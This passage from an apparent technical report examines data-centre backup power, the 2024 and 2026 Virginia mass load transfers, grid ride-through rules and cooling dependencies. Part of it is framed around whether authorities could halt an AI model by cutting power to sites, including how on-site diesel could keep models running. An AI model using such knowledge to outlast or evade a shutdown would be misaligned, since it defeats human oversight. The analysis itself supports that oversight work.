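- 27,000 litres × 48 hours ≈ 1.3 million litres

| Load | Diesel per hour | Diesel for 48 hours | Tankers of 30,000 litres |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One 2 MW pod | 540 litres | 26,000 litres | About one every two days |
| 100 MW | 27,000 litres | 1.3 million litres | About one an hour |
| 1 GW | 270,000 litres | 13 million litres | Nine an hour |

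A single pod's 48-hour fuel supply fits in one large tank near the generator. A 1 GW site would need about 500 such tanks, or fewer but much larger ones. If a site draws 70% of its capacity, which is typical, a 48-hour supply lasts nearly three days.

To run for longer, the site needs fuel deliveries. Operators commonly sign contracts with fuel suppliers that promise them priority in an emergency. One tanker an hour is realistic for a 100 MW site with good roads. Nine an hour would be very hard to sustain, particularly if hospitals and other data centres nearby were also running on diesel. Donnellan and colleagues warn that a grid failure can itself disrupt diesel supplies. A site that needs nine tankers an hour could probably run for about as long as the fuel already in its tanks lasts.

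Generators also stop if the fuel on site cannot reach the engines. In June 2020, a fuel supply fault shut down generators at a Google Cloud site during planned substation maintenance. Operators took about an hour to start bringing them back online.

Air permits limit how long backup generators can legally run. Under long-standing federal rules in the United States, an emergency engine may run for as long as an emergency lasts, but for only 100 hours a year for maintenance and testing. State and local permits often also cap total hours. A cap of 500 hours, for example, would allow about three weeks of continuous running. These limits could matter if a utility disconnected a site for months, but the operator would probably run out of fuel first.

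Some people expect diesel generators to run much more in future. *The AI boom could shift diesel generators from backup to everyday use* (Wellinghoff, Baclig and Kaun, 2026) warns of more pollution and noise for people living nearby. Wellinghoff, Baclig and Kaun work for a company that develops batteries, which compete with diesel generators.

### The Atlanta site

IEEE describes diesel generators that can carry a facility's full load as the standard source of backup power. Among the operators surveyed by Donnellan and colleagues, 44% most often use 2N power equipment and another 40% most often use N+1. But the survey covers all kinds of data centre, most of them far smaller than the sites that train the largest models.

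Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) states that the company's Fairwater site near Atlanta, by contrast, has no on-site generation, UPS systems or "dual-corded distribution" for its GPUs. (Dual-corded servers have two power cords, each supplied by a separate path.) The site has 636 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026). Backing up all of it for 48 hours would take more than 300 generators of 2 MW and about 8 million litres of diesel, not counting cooling.

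Microsoft says it chose the location for its reliable grid power and that the site is "capable of achieving 4×9 availability at 3×9 cost". Four nines means 99.99% availability, or about 53 minutes of downtime a year, while three nines means 99.9%, or 8.8 hours. The claim is plausible, because the earlier example of two feeds that share a tenth of their failures also gives 53 minutes. But Microsoft does not say how many feeds the site has, and the figure describes what the site can achieve rather than its record.

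The company cites lower cost and faster construction, and a rough calculation supports both. About 560 MW of the 636 MW would go to the AI servers, by Epoch AI's rule of thumb. That much computing costs about $1 million an hour at the rent Anthropic has reportedly agreed to pay in West Virginia. Generators at the price of Anthropic's gas engines would cost $1.1 billion, or about $75 million a year over 15 years. They would pay for themselves only if they prevented about 72 hours of lost computing each year.

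Emergency diesel generators may be cheaper than engines built for continuous use. At half the price, the break-even point would be 36 hours, still well above the 8.8 hours of downtime a year that 99.9% availability allows. Restarting after each outage also takes time, so a site with frequent short outages could reach the break-even point. The construction schedule is probably a stronger reason for omitting backup generators, since opening one month earlier gains about 730 hours of computing.

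Microsoft's statement covers only the GPUs and does not list what still has backup. Data storage, network switches and control systems most likely do, because they would need only about 80 MW and storage can take a long time to recover from a sudden loss of power, as the outage in the UK showed. The Atlanta site also has energy storage, but Microsoft says it is meant to smooth out changes in power demand.

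It is unclear how many other sites will follow. Donnellan and colleagues report that developers built some large training sites quickly and with relatively little backup, using designs similar to those for cryptocurrency mining. But the researchers also see a more recent trend towards higher resilience, such as Tier III.

If the grid supply to Microsoft's Atlanta site failed, its GPUs would stop almost immediately. At a site with full backup, computing might continue unaffected for two days. Anyone planning to halt a model by disconnecting a site would need to know which parts of the site have backup power. They would also need to know where else the model runs, because Microsoft has linked Atlanta to its other AI sites.

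### Why training can do without backup

A training run stopped by a power cut loses only the work since its last checkpoint, plus the time it takes to restart. A run on 100,000 GPUs already recovers from about 80 hardware failures a day, so a few power cuts a year add little to the total.

Unlike an ordinary failure, a power cut hits every machine at once. Backup checkpoints in the memory of other machines in the cluster protect a training run if one server breaks, but they disappear if the whole site loses power. The run then has to restart from an older checkpoint on permanent storage. Donnellan and colleagues warn that a major power or cooling failure could be expensive for this reason, even if no customer notices it.

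Serving has less room for delay. When a replica loses power, a user waiting for an answer gets an error message, and a checkpoint does not help. The operator can send later requests to another site only if that site has enough free capacity. When the UK data centre failed, the traffic that moved to Google Cloud's neighbouring facilities overloaded some of them and caused errors there too.

Operators therefore have good reason to serve models from buildings with full backup and train them in cheaper ones, but the division is not strict. Microsoft designed the Fairwater sites for several kinds of work, including reinforcement learning and producing synthetic training data. Both involve running a model to generate text, as serving does, but no user is waiting for the output.

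### How AI training wears out equipment

Training causes large swings in power demand because the chips work in step. They draw the most power while calculating and less while exchanging results. Demand can fall close to zero while they save a checkpoint, and it drops sharply when a run ends. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues cite Google data in which an AI data centre's load fluctuated by about 15 MW, compared with 1.5 MW at an ordinary cloud data centre.

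Estimates for the biggest sites are much larger. *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids*, a Bloomberg investigation by Malik, quotes one executive who says that half of a gigawatt site's demand can switch on and off every few seconds. Another says that demand can briefly exceed a site's design capacity by 50%. Both run companies that make power equipment, so these figures are best treated as upper estimates.

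Generators cannot follow such fast changes. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, a fossil-fuel generator can change its output by 5 to 50 MW a minute. Even 20 generators at the top of that range would need 30 seconds to adjust to a 500 MW swing.

The mismatch also strains the generators. When demand jumps, the extra electrical load slows the generator's shaft, and the control system feeds the engine more fuel to bring the speed back up. When demand drops, the reverse happens. Each swing twists the shaft and changes the temperature of the hot parts, and after enough repetitions the metal can crack.

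Every charge and discharge wears a battery slightly, so UPS batteries designed for a few emergencies a year can wear out quickly if they smooth a training load all day. Suppose that a site's load alternates between 100% and 50% every 10 seconds, and that its batteries smooth this to a steady 75%. In each 20-second cycle, the batteries supply a quarter of the full load for 10 seconds, which uses 0.8% of the energy in a battery that can carry the full load for five minutes. That happens 4,320 times a day, which adds up to 36 full cycles. At that rate, a lithium-ion battery rated for 5,000 cycles would reach its limit in less than five months, and a lead-acid battery rated for 300 would last about a week. Real batteries should last longer, because shallow cycles do less damage than full ones.

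Malik, citing the Uptime Institute and others who work with operators, found that some batteries have needed replacing within months or even weeks. Several people described broken cranks on small gas engines. One person said that turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis had developed cracks. SpaceX did not respond to a request for comment. The head of a hydrogen power company reported cracked turbines at much smaller sites in the UK.

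The investigation draws on interviews with more than three dozen specialists, nearly all of whom said the strain was evident. This is good evidence that the problem is real and widespread, but it does not establish how common the failures are, and some of the interviewees sell solutions. A person who finances data centres told Malik that some sites are running only about 80% of the time. If so, those sites are down for around 1,750 hours a year, about 200 times as long as 99.9% uptime allows.

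The problem is also delaying new plants. The developer of the 2.67 GW Kilby project in Texas has allowed extra time for engineering and now expects to deliver power in 2028 instead of 2027.

Operators have three main ways to reduce the swings, and Microsoft uses all of them. Software can give the chips extra work during quiet moments so their power use stays level. This is quick to introduce but wastes electricity, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate the cost at tens of millions of dollars a year for a gigawatt site. The chips can also limit their own power use, which cuts off the peaks but may slow the work.

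The third method is energy storage. Batteries charge when demand falls and discharge when it rises, so the generators or the grid supply close to the average demand. Large battery systems can change their output by hundreds of megawatts within seconds. xAI installed Tesla's Megapack batteries at Colossus for this purpose. Capacitors, which store charge without a chemical reaction, can handle the fastest changes and prevent much of the wear on the batteries. Flywheels do a similar job by storing energy in a heavy spinning wheel. Several of the people Malik interviewed said new sites have too little of this equipment because developers are in a hurry.

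Stopping a large training run creates the same kind of swing. If the job uses hundreds of megawatts, that load disappears instantly unless storage or other work takes its place. At a site with its own power plant, it would be safer to save a checkpoint and then shut the chips down in groups over several minutes, so the engines have time to reduce their output.

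## What happens when data centres drop off the grid

When grid voltage fluctuates, a data centre's own controls may switch it to batteries and generators within a fraction of a second. In northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, many sites have switched to backup power at the same moment. Their computers apparently kept running, but the sudden fall in demand disturbed the grid across the eastern United States. These events are the closest thing to a real test of disconnecting many data centres at once.

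### Six dips in 82 seconds

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230 kV transmission line. The *Incident Review* from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the power grid, describes what followed. It does not name the place, but PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., puts the event in the part of its network that Dominion Energy serves.

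The broken arrester caused a short circuit, or fault, which pulled down the voltage on the lines around it. Breakers at both ends of the line opened within a few hundredths of a second, and the voltage recovered. Many faults on overhead lines clear by themselves, so breakers usually close again automatically to test whether the line is usable. This fault was permanent, so every attempt to reconnect the line caused another dip, for a total of six dips in 82 seconds.

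The six dips lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds each, about a third of a second in total, and cut the voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal. The grid's protection worked correctly, yet about 1,500 MW of demand disappeared, all of it from data centres. NERC found that the customers' own controls had disconnected all of this load, and utility equipment none of it.

How long a site stayed off the grid depended on its UPS and control settings. A battery UPS normally returns the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Some sites instead have a rotary UPS, in which a heavy flywheel supplies power while a diesel engine starts. Staff usually have to switch the load back to the grid by hand. Other sites have controls that count voltage dips and, typically after three in one minute, move the site to its backup supply until somebody reconnects it.

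About 1,260 MW of load disconnected at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off the grid for hours. NERC attributes most of the loss to automatic reconnection attempts on the line combined with dip counting in the data centres. Each makes sense on its own, but nobody had coordinated the two.

### A larger loss in July 2026

Another 230 kV line in northern Virginia failed at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents preliminary findings from PJM and Dominion. Badly tightened bolts had apparently caused a joint to overheat, and a conductor pulled free. The breakers cleared the fault in two or three AC cycles (33 to 50 milliseconds) and again tried several times to reconnect the line.

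Early reports put the lost load at more than 3 GW. PJM later put it at about 3,800 MW, the largest such loss it has recorded. Total demand fell by 3.8% across PJM's region, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, and by 22% in Dominion's area. The lost load was about equal to the peak demand of three campuses the size of New Carlisle.

The load left the grid in two waves. Data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power during attempts to reconnect the line. This loss of demand raised the voltage on the remaining network, and about a minute later the high voltage caused another 1,099 MW to switch. The two waves add up to slightly more than the total, perhaps because some sites had already returned to the grid.

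Dominion said publicly that the data centres' internal controls had disconnected them and started their backup systems, according to Shafaqna's *Sudden power outage at Virginia data centers* (2026). Ed Baine, who runs Dominion's utilities, told investors the company would typically expect data centres to stay connected through such a brief disturbance, Baxtel reports. The chair of PJM's operating committee said the data centres were too sensitive and were disconnecting too early.

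Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems at Amazon Web Services, partly defends the operators in POWER's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. He argues that a cautious setting is reasonable for a single building, because switching to batteries does almost no harm, while losing a rack does a lot. But operators copied the same designs and settings from campus to campus, so the buildings all reacted together and left a grid that was still working.

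| | 10 July 2024 | 22 July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Load that left the grid | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 MW |
| Highest frequency (normal is 60 Hz) | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
| Time for the grid to recover its balance | About 4 minutes | Within 9 minutes |
| Time for the load to return | Hours for most of it | Within 30 minutes |

PJM also recorded a loss of about 1,500 MW in Dominion's area on 17 February 2025. NERC has found similar behaviour among cryptocurrency mines outside Virginia.

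### Whether the computers kept running

PJM and Dominion describe load moving to backup generation, so the equipment kept drawing power from another source. Savalia, who knows such systems well, writes that in a typical transfer the building keeps computing without losing a single transaction. This general description does not establish what happened at each site on 22 July. According to ServerNews' *Сбой в «Аллее дата-центров» привёл к мгновенному отключению 3 ГВт мощностей* (2026), the companies have not disclosed which sites transferred or how many.

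The quick return of the load in 2026 is better evidence that the computers kept running. Computers that lose power can take hours to restart, as they did at Google's UK data centre, but the operators in Virginia moved their load back to the grid within half an hour. This isn't proof, because a utility's meter records how much power a site draws but not what the computers are doing with it.

This result applies to sites with full backup power. At a site like Microsoft's in Atlanta, whose GPUs have no UPS, voltage dips as deep as those of 2024 could well have stopped the chips. Server power supplies store only enough charge for a few hundredths of a second, so a dip of 66 milliseconds could outlast that charge. A training run there would then have had to restart from a checkpoint.

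### Why a sudden loss of demand disturbs the grid

The grid stores very little electricity, so power plants have to match demand from second to second. When 3,800 MW of demand disappears, the plants at first produce as much as before, and the surplus energy makes their generators spin faster. All the large generators on a connected grid turn in step, so the frequency rises everywhere. The plants' automatic controls then reduce their output, and the grid operator tells some plants to reduce it further.

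If both events started from exactly 60 Hz, the frequency rose by 0.031 Hz for each gigawatt lost in 2024 and by 0.024 Hz in 2026. At those rates, a loss of roughly 40 to 50 GW would raise it to 61.2 Hz, the highest frequency at which PJM wants data centres to be able to run indefinitely. The real relationship is not so simple, and problems would start well before that point. The eastern grid is so large that frequency was not the most pressing danger in Virginia. Texas has its own, much smaller grid, where the same loss would raise the frequency more.

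High voltage is a more local problem. Large flows of power tend to lower the voltage along a line, so utilities use banks of capacitors to raise it again. If the demand disappears, the capacitors keep raising the voltage even though the line no longer needs it. In 2024 the voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators had to switch some capacitors off. In 2026 automatic protection disconnected several banks, and the utility also connected reactors, which are large coils that lower the voltage.

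After the 2026 event, PJM said it had no significant effect on the grid's reliability. But in a November announcement of new rules, PJM (2026) wrote that these load transfers "posed serious threats to the reliability and safety of the grid." By then, PJM wanted federal approval for the rules, so it had a reason to stress the danger. The concern is still credible, because the size of the largest event grew from 1,500 to 3,800 MW in two years and PJM expects far more data centres to connect by 2030.

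### Disconnecting many sites on purpose

PJM already serves around 10 GW of large computing sites. If an authority ordered utilities to open the breakers to all of them at once, the grid could lose more than two and a half times as much load as in July 2026. At the rates above, the frequency would rise by about 0.24 to 0.31 Hz. In areas with many data centres, the voltage might rise enough to disconnect other customers or nearby power plants. Nobody has tested an event of this size, so the consequences are hard to predict.

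The grid would take the shock immediately, while the models at sites with full backup could keep running on diesel.

An orderly reduction would start by gradually shutting down the computers, as at a site with its own power plant. With advance notice, PJM could lower power plant output at the same pace, and utilities could switch off capacitors before the voltage got too high. Once the computers had stopped, opening the breakers would remove little load.

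Correcting the imbalance need not take long. In 2026 PJM brought its imbalance back within the permitted limit nine minutes after an unexpected loss of 3,800 MW, a rate of about 420 MW a minute. At that rate, 10 GW would take about 24 minutes. It could take longer, since some plants cannot reduce their output below a certain level and demand is lower at night. But even a few hours would be short compared with the time a site could run on its generators.

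Reconnection needs similar care. NERC recommends that grid operators limit how fast large loads return, because power plants need time to increase their output. In the 2026 event, the data centres themselves transferred their load back to the grid. After a deliberate shutdown, the authority that ordered it would presumably want to control when the load returned.

### Rules for staying connected

Ride-through means staying connected to the grid during a brief voltage or frequency disturbance. Regulators have long been concerned with whether power plants can do this, and more recently with whether wind and solar farms can, since their electronics used to disconnect too easily. PJM adopted voluntary guidelines for those generators in 2019. Grid operators are now writing ride-through requirements for data centres.

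Texas has gone furthest. The state's utility commission approved ride-through requirements for large computing sites on the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) on 9 July 2026, and they took effect on 1 August, POWER reports. NERC's working group on large loads has recommended ERCOT's requirements as a baseline for future rules across its territory, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Risk*.

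PJM filed its own proposal on 16 November with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states. The proposal covers sites of 50 MW or more and would take effect on 16 January 2027. New sites would have to comply before they connect, and existing ones would generally have a year to comply.

PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (September 2026) sets out how long a site would have to stay connected at each voltage. PJM may have changed some details before filing.

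| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time connected |
| --- | --- |
| Above 110%, up to 120% | 1 second |
| 90% to 110% | No limit |
| 80% to just under 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to just under 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| Below 50% | 0.25 seconds |

The longest dip in 2024 lasted 0.066 seconds, so the draft would have required the data centres to stay connected through every one. It would also bar sites from transferring to backup power just because several dips had occurred, unless their equipment required it. Even then, sites would have to tolerate at least six dips in 90 seconds, and the 2024 event had six in 82 seconds.

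The site would have to return to at least 90% of its pre-dip demand within two seconds of the voltage recovering. That would be difficult for a site whose GPUs have no UPS, because a server that has switched off takes minutes to restart. If the final rules keep this requirement, such a site in PJM's region would probably need batteries or capacitors to keep its chips powered during the dip. The draft requirements are looser for cooling equipment, which may disconnect when the voltage falls below 35% of normal.

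NERC is moving more slowly. In April 2026 it proposed to bring computing sites of 20 MW or more under its standards (Climate Solutions Law, *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*). It later raised the threshold to 50 MW, for sites that connect at 100 kV or higher. On 16 July, six days before the record load loss, FERC ordered NERC to submit its first standards by the end of the year.

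In October, the proposed standards still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). NERC and PJM each submitted a proposal to FERC in November (POWER, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

According to PJM's summary of the drafts, NERC's first standards would make utilities set connection requirements for computing sites and make grid planners specify the data they need to model how those sites behave. The standards do not set minimum ride-through times, which should follow in 2027. A PJM executive quoted by Utility Dive says such requirements need to be in place before the load connects.

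Savalia points out that compliance has a drawback, because riding through a disturbance lets it travel further into the building. Some sites can comply by changing their settings, but others would need new firmware or a redesign that takes years, and some existing equipment may not be able to comply at all. He also wants utilities to publish how they try to reconnect their lines so that data centre engineers can choose compatible settings, a request that seems fair given what happened in 2024.

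These rules would make accidental mass disconnections less likely, but they would not stop a utility or a data centre's own staff from disconnecting the site on purpose.

### Orders to switch to backup power

Authorities can also ask data centres to leave the grid when electricity is scarce. The purpose is to free power for other customers, so the grid operator usually does not mind whether the computers stop or run on generators.

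**Federal emergency orders.** Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the US energy secretary order temporary changes in how companies generate and deliver electricity during an emergency. Such an order can override environmental rules, including limits on how many hours diesel generators may run.

T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers 'Maximum Gen Alert'* describes an order that covered 13 to 16 October 2026, when warm weather coincided with planned maintenance at power plants. The order authorised PJM to direct backup generators to run as a last resort before declaring the highest level of energy emergency. It is unclear whether PJM used this authority. The Energy Department estimates that the country has more than 35 GW of unused backup generation.

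An order like this moves a site's load onto its own generators but doesn't stop its computing. The order is also temporary. A site that ran on diesel for all four days would need about twice the fuel in a 48-hour supply, but a last-resort order would more likely apply for a few hours at a time.

**PJM's procedure.** PJM can issue an emergency warning that large customers may have to switch to backup generators. They must then be ready to do so within 15 minutes. PJM (2026) lists two such warnings in July 2026. One came on the evening of 2 July, during a heatwave, when power plant outages and overloaded lines threatened the supply around Baltimore and Washington and in Dominion's area. PJM did not order the switch during that heatwave, according to ReliabilityFirst, which oversees grid reliability in much of PJM's region.

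With 15 minutes' notice, PJM can prepare for the fall in demand. If several gigawatts of data centres switched in the same second, the effect on the grid could resemble the events in Virginia, so staggering the switches would be sensible.

PJM also wanted the power to make some large customers reduce their demand before an emergency began. E&E News' *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* describes the plan, which would have started in June 2027, applied to customers without their own generation, and paid them for the reductions. On 9 October FERC approved a registry of sites of 50 MW or more but rejected the plan for reductions. FERC found that the reductions would intrude on the states' authority over retail rates and appeared to discriminate against large customers.

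How often grid operators may reduce a data centre's power supply is still undecided. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) reports that PJM and five other regional grid operators have filed new proposals, which differ on this point.

A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, applies to large electricity users, generally those of 75 MW or more. Sites that connect after 2025 must have arrangements, including any necessary equipment, that let the utility cut their supply when ERCOT, the grid operator, orders emergency power cuts to prevent a wider blackout. Some press coverage called this a "kill switch". The law sets no fixed notice period for these cuts.

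The law also gives ERCOT a milder option in an energy emergency. After reasonable notice, it can have a utility require certain large sites to either run their backup generators or reduce demand. ERCOT must also set up a voluntary scheme that pays large users to reduce demand, with at least 24 hours' notice.

| Power | Who can order it | Which sites | Notice | Known use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
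| Section 202(c) order of October 2026 | The energy secretary authorises PJM to direct backup generators | Sites with backup generation in PJM's region | No period reported | In force for four days; use of the generators unclear |
| PJM's backup generator procedure | PJM | Large customers in the affected areas | Ready within 15 minutes | Two warnings in July 2026 |
| Texas: emergency power cuts | ERCOT, through the utility | 75 MW or more, connected after 2025 | No fixed period | Unclear |
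| Texas: backup power or reduced demand | ERCOT, through the utility | Certain sites of 75 MW or more with backup generators | "Reasonable" | Unclear |

Only the Texas power cuts let a utility disconnect a site without its operator's cooperation, and even then, generators on the site could keep the computers running. Under the milder Texas option, a data centre can comply by running its backup generators instead of switching off any chips.

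## Cooling and water

A site with full backup power can run for a day or two after it loses the grid, but only if its cooling keeps working. The electricity a chip uses becomes heat because the chip moves nothing and stores almost no energy. A single 120 kW rack gives off as much heat as 60 household electric heaters of 2 kW each. If the cooling fails completely, the chips can reach their temperature limit in less than a minute.

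### From the chip to the outside air

In a liquid-cooled rack, a cold plate, which is a metal block with narrow channels, sits on top of each GPU. Coolant (usually water with additives) flows through the channels and picks up the chip's heat. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) calls this method the industry standard for the dense racks that AI requires.

The warm coolant flows to a coolant distribution unit, a cabinet with pumps and a heat exchanger. In the heat exchanger, the coolant and the building's water pass on opposite sides of thin metal plates, so heat crosses but the liquids don't mix. This keeps dirt in the building's pipes away from the narrow channels on the chips. The building's water then carries the heat to equipment outdoors, usually on the roof or beside the hall.

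The simplest outdoor equipment is a dry cooler, in which fans blow air across tubes full of warm water. It can cool the water only to a few degrees above the air temperature. A cooling tower lets some of the water evaporate, which can bring the rest below the air temperature if the air is dry. A chiller is a large refrigeration machine that can make water cold in any normal weather, but it uses much more electricity and still needs fans or a tower to release the heat.

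A site may not need all of these. *A GPU Spatial Processing System for CHIME* (2020) describes a Canadian radio telescope whose computer is cooled without a chiller, using a sealed loop in each rack, a heat exchanger, a shared loop and one large dry cooler.

Whether a site can do without chillers depends on how warm the coolant may be. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) gives 27 °C as a typical temperature for coolant supplied to the racks. A dry cooler could provide that only when the outside air is about 20 °C or cooler. Patria.cz's *Vedra testují digitální infrastrukturu*, a Czech article on heatwaves, mentions new servers that accept coolant at up to 45 °C, which a dry cooler can provide on all but the hottest days. But warmer coolant also makes the chips hotter, as *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) points out. They then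 have less margin if something goes wrong.

### How much coolant a rack needs

The heat a coolant removes follows a simple formula:

heat removed = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

Specific heat is the energy that warms one kilogram by one degree. For water it is about 4.19 kJ. Temperature differences are in kelvin (K), and a rise of 1 K is the same as a rise of 1 °C. If the water warms by 10 K on its way through a 120 kW rack:

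- 120 kW ÷ (4.19 × 10) ≈ 2.9 kg of water a second

The 690 racks of the 100 MW site in the earlier example would need about 2,000 kg, or two cubic metres, every second.

Air can also cool racks, but not easily at this power density. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* puts the heat capacity of liquids at up to four times that of air, which is right for equal masses. But water is also about 800 times as dense as air, so a cubic metre of it carries roughly 3,500 times as much heat. Cooling the 120 kW rack with air alone would take about 10 cubic metres a second, moving through the whole front of the cabinet at about 27 km/h. An ordinary 11 kW rack needs less than one cubic metre a second, which fans can easily supply.

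### How quickly things heat up

Suppose that the chillers stop but the pumps keep running. The water in the pipes goes on absorbing heat and gets warmer each time it passes through the racks. With 5,000 kg of water and 1 MW of heat, a rise of 10 K takes:

- 5,000 × 4.19 × 10 ≈ 210,000 kJ
- 210,000 kJ ÷ 1,000 kJ per second = 210 seconds, or three and a half minutes

This calculation assumes that the water mixes perfectly and absorbs all the heat, and that the chips stay at full power. Pipes and metal parts also absorb some heat, which adds time. A site that normally runs close to its temperature limit might have less than 10 K to spare, which would leave less time.

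If the pumps stop as well, heat builds up in the cold plates because the water no longer carries it away. A chip that gives off 1 kW would warm one kilogram of copper by about 2.6 °C every second, so copper that started at 60 °C would pass 85 °C in about ten seconds.

ASHRAE, the American engineering society that publishes temperature guidelines for data centres, says in a request for research proposals that air-cooled servers take 5 to 10 minutes to heat up. Liquid-cooled servers at full load began to slow down about 30 seconds after the coolant stopped flowing. Those servers were rated at no more than 160 watts, a fraction of what one AI chip now draws, so today's AI servers would probably slow down sooner. ASHRAE asks for more research on this point.

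### How chips slow down and switch off

GPUs have built-in temperature sensors. Near a set limit, the chip throttles, which means it lowers its clock speed and voltage so that it does less work and gives off less heat. *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) puts the limit at about 85 °C for NVIDIA's V100, an older GPU, and cites normal temperatures of 50 to 72 °C for air-cooled AI equipment. If the chip keeps getting hotter, its power is cut at a second, higher limit. These protections are part of the hardware and firmware, so they don't depend on the software that runs the model.

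Throttling the chips reduces the heat they produce, and halving that heat would extend the three and a half minutes to seven. In a training run, throttling hot machines also slows the cool ones, because the chips work in step.

*ETCInfer* (2026) notes that throttled chips serving a model answer fewer requests, and that most of the software that distributes requests ignores temperature, so it may keep sending work to a GPU that is already too hot. Long periods of throttling also increase errors and wear.

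### Why some pumps need batteries

When the grid fails, the UPS batteries keep the chips running at full power, so the chips keep producing heat. If the cooling equipment has no power until the generators start, nothing removes that heat.

ACHR News, a cooling industry trade publication, describes a model of this gap at an air-cooled data centre, with deliberately cautious assumptions. The first generator is ready 10 seconds after the power fails, and some pumps and the room's fans restart at 20 seconds. The chillers get power again by 45 seconds, but they need time to restart and cool the water, so full cooling returns only after eight and a half minutes.

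A liquid-cooled hall might overheat within the first minute of a power cut if its pumps stop, so the pumps that feed the cold plates need UPS power. Pushing two cubic metres of coolant a second against a pressure of 3 bar takes only about 0.9 MW at 70% efficiency, or 1% of the IT load at the 100 MW site. The pumps of the building loop might double that. Chillers that use one unit of electricity for every five units of heat they remove would need about 17 MW, so operators normally run them on the generators instead of the UPS and use stored cold water until they restart. Eight and a half minutes of cooling would take about 12,000 kg of water per megawatt, more than twice the amount in the example.

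The problem is smaller at Microsoft's Atlanta site, where the GPUs have no UPS and stop producing heat as soon as the power fails.

The control systems need reliable power too, as the July 2026 cooling failure in the Netherlands shows. Google Cloud traced it to a chiller controller that went offline during the voltage drop. The chillers still had power, but the controller did not signal the water pumps to restart, so no water flowed and the chillers shut down. The backup cooling was unavailable because of construction work.

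Storage machines began shutting down about 70 minutes after the fault, and after two hours the hall had reached 44 °C. Staff eventually got the pumps running by switching them to manual, then connected the chiller controllers to a portable UPS. This was an ordinary cloud hall, and one full of 120 kW racks would presumably have heated up much faster.

Standards for liquid cooling still lag behind the technology. The Uptime Institute (2023) found no recognised standards for making liquid cooling resilient. In 2024 ASHRAE issued guidance warning that a loss of cooling "can be catastrophic" with the most powerful chips, Data Center Dynamics reports. A later companion bulletin adds a checklist for inspecting cold-plate systems but is only advisory, according to StorageReview. ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, says designers already typically protect the water supply by laying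 the pipes in a ring, so water can reach the equipment by more than one route.

### Which designs need a constant water supply

Operators often describe their cooling as a closed loop, which usually means that the same liquid circulates through pipes in the racks for years and needs only small top-ups. The site's water use also depends on the outdoor equipment that removes heat from the building. A site with a cooling tower needs new water all the time, while one with a dry cooler or an air-cooled chiller hardly depends on a water supply.

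Evaporating one kilogram of water removes about 2,400 kJ, nearly 60 times as much as warming it by 10 K. A site that gets rid of 100 MW this way evaporates about 42 kg a second, or 3,600 cubic metres a day. The minerals in the water stay behind, so staff have to drain some of it and refill the system. If they let the minerals build up to five times their original concentration, the site needs about 4,500 cubic metres a day. (This is an upper estimate, since some of the heat leaves by simply warming the air.)

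Public figures on how much water sites store are hard to find. The 100 MW site would need a water tank the size of nearly two Olympic swimming pools to match a 24-hour supply of diesel. Delivery by road would take a 30,000-litre tanker of water about every ten minutes, compared with one an hour for diesel. If the water main failed, a site that relies entirely on evaporation and has small water tanks could therefore lose its cooling before it ran out of fuel.

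Many new AI sites avoid this dependence on water. The Abilene campus was planned with dry cooling, according to Lockwood's notes on the project. Dry cooling uses more electricity. Epoch AI's estimates for the campus imply that each building needs about 43% more power at peak than its IT load alone, compared with the 20% extra that Epoch assumes for companies such as Google and Amazon.

### Heatwaves and drought

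In a drought, the local utility is more likely to restrict large users, with some warning, than to stop supplying water suddenly. The operator then has to reduce its computing, bring in water or switch to dry cooling equipment if the site has any.

Extreme heat acts faster and affects dry systems too. The amount of heat a dry cooler can release depends on how much hotter its water is than the outside air. Water arriving at 50 °C is 30 °C hotter than the air on a 20 °C day but only 10 °C hotter on a 40 °C day, so the same cooler removes roughly a third as much heat on the hotter day. Chillers also lose capacity in hot weather and draw more power.

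Hale (2026) reports in *The summer heat is hitting data centers hard* that more than half of the world's data centre capacity is at risk from rising temperatures, heatwaves, drought and water stress. This figure describes exposure and does not predict how many sites will fail. The more specific worry is that heat can damage the power supply and the cooling at once. In Turin, temperatures of about 38 °C overheated underground cables and caused repeated power cuts, according to Patria.cz.

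### What happened when cooling failed

In July 2022, on the day the UK reached a record 40 °C, several redundant cooling systems failed together at a Google data centre in London. Google Cloud's *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability* (2022) puts the first alert at 14:33 local time. Google first shut down low-priority virtual machines to reduce the heat. Three and a half hours after the alert, engineers powered down the building to prevent damage.

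Repairing the cooling took another four hours, and restoring most services took 14 more. Oracle also switched off equipment in London to prevent what it called "uncontrolled hardware failures" (Tech Newsday's *Google And Oracle Data Cloud Shut Down As U.K. Battles Heatwave*). A London hospital trust also had an outage (Data Center Dynamics, 2022). The heat was a common cause, and spare chillers are of limited use when the weather is hotter than any of them were designed for.

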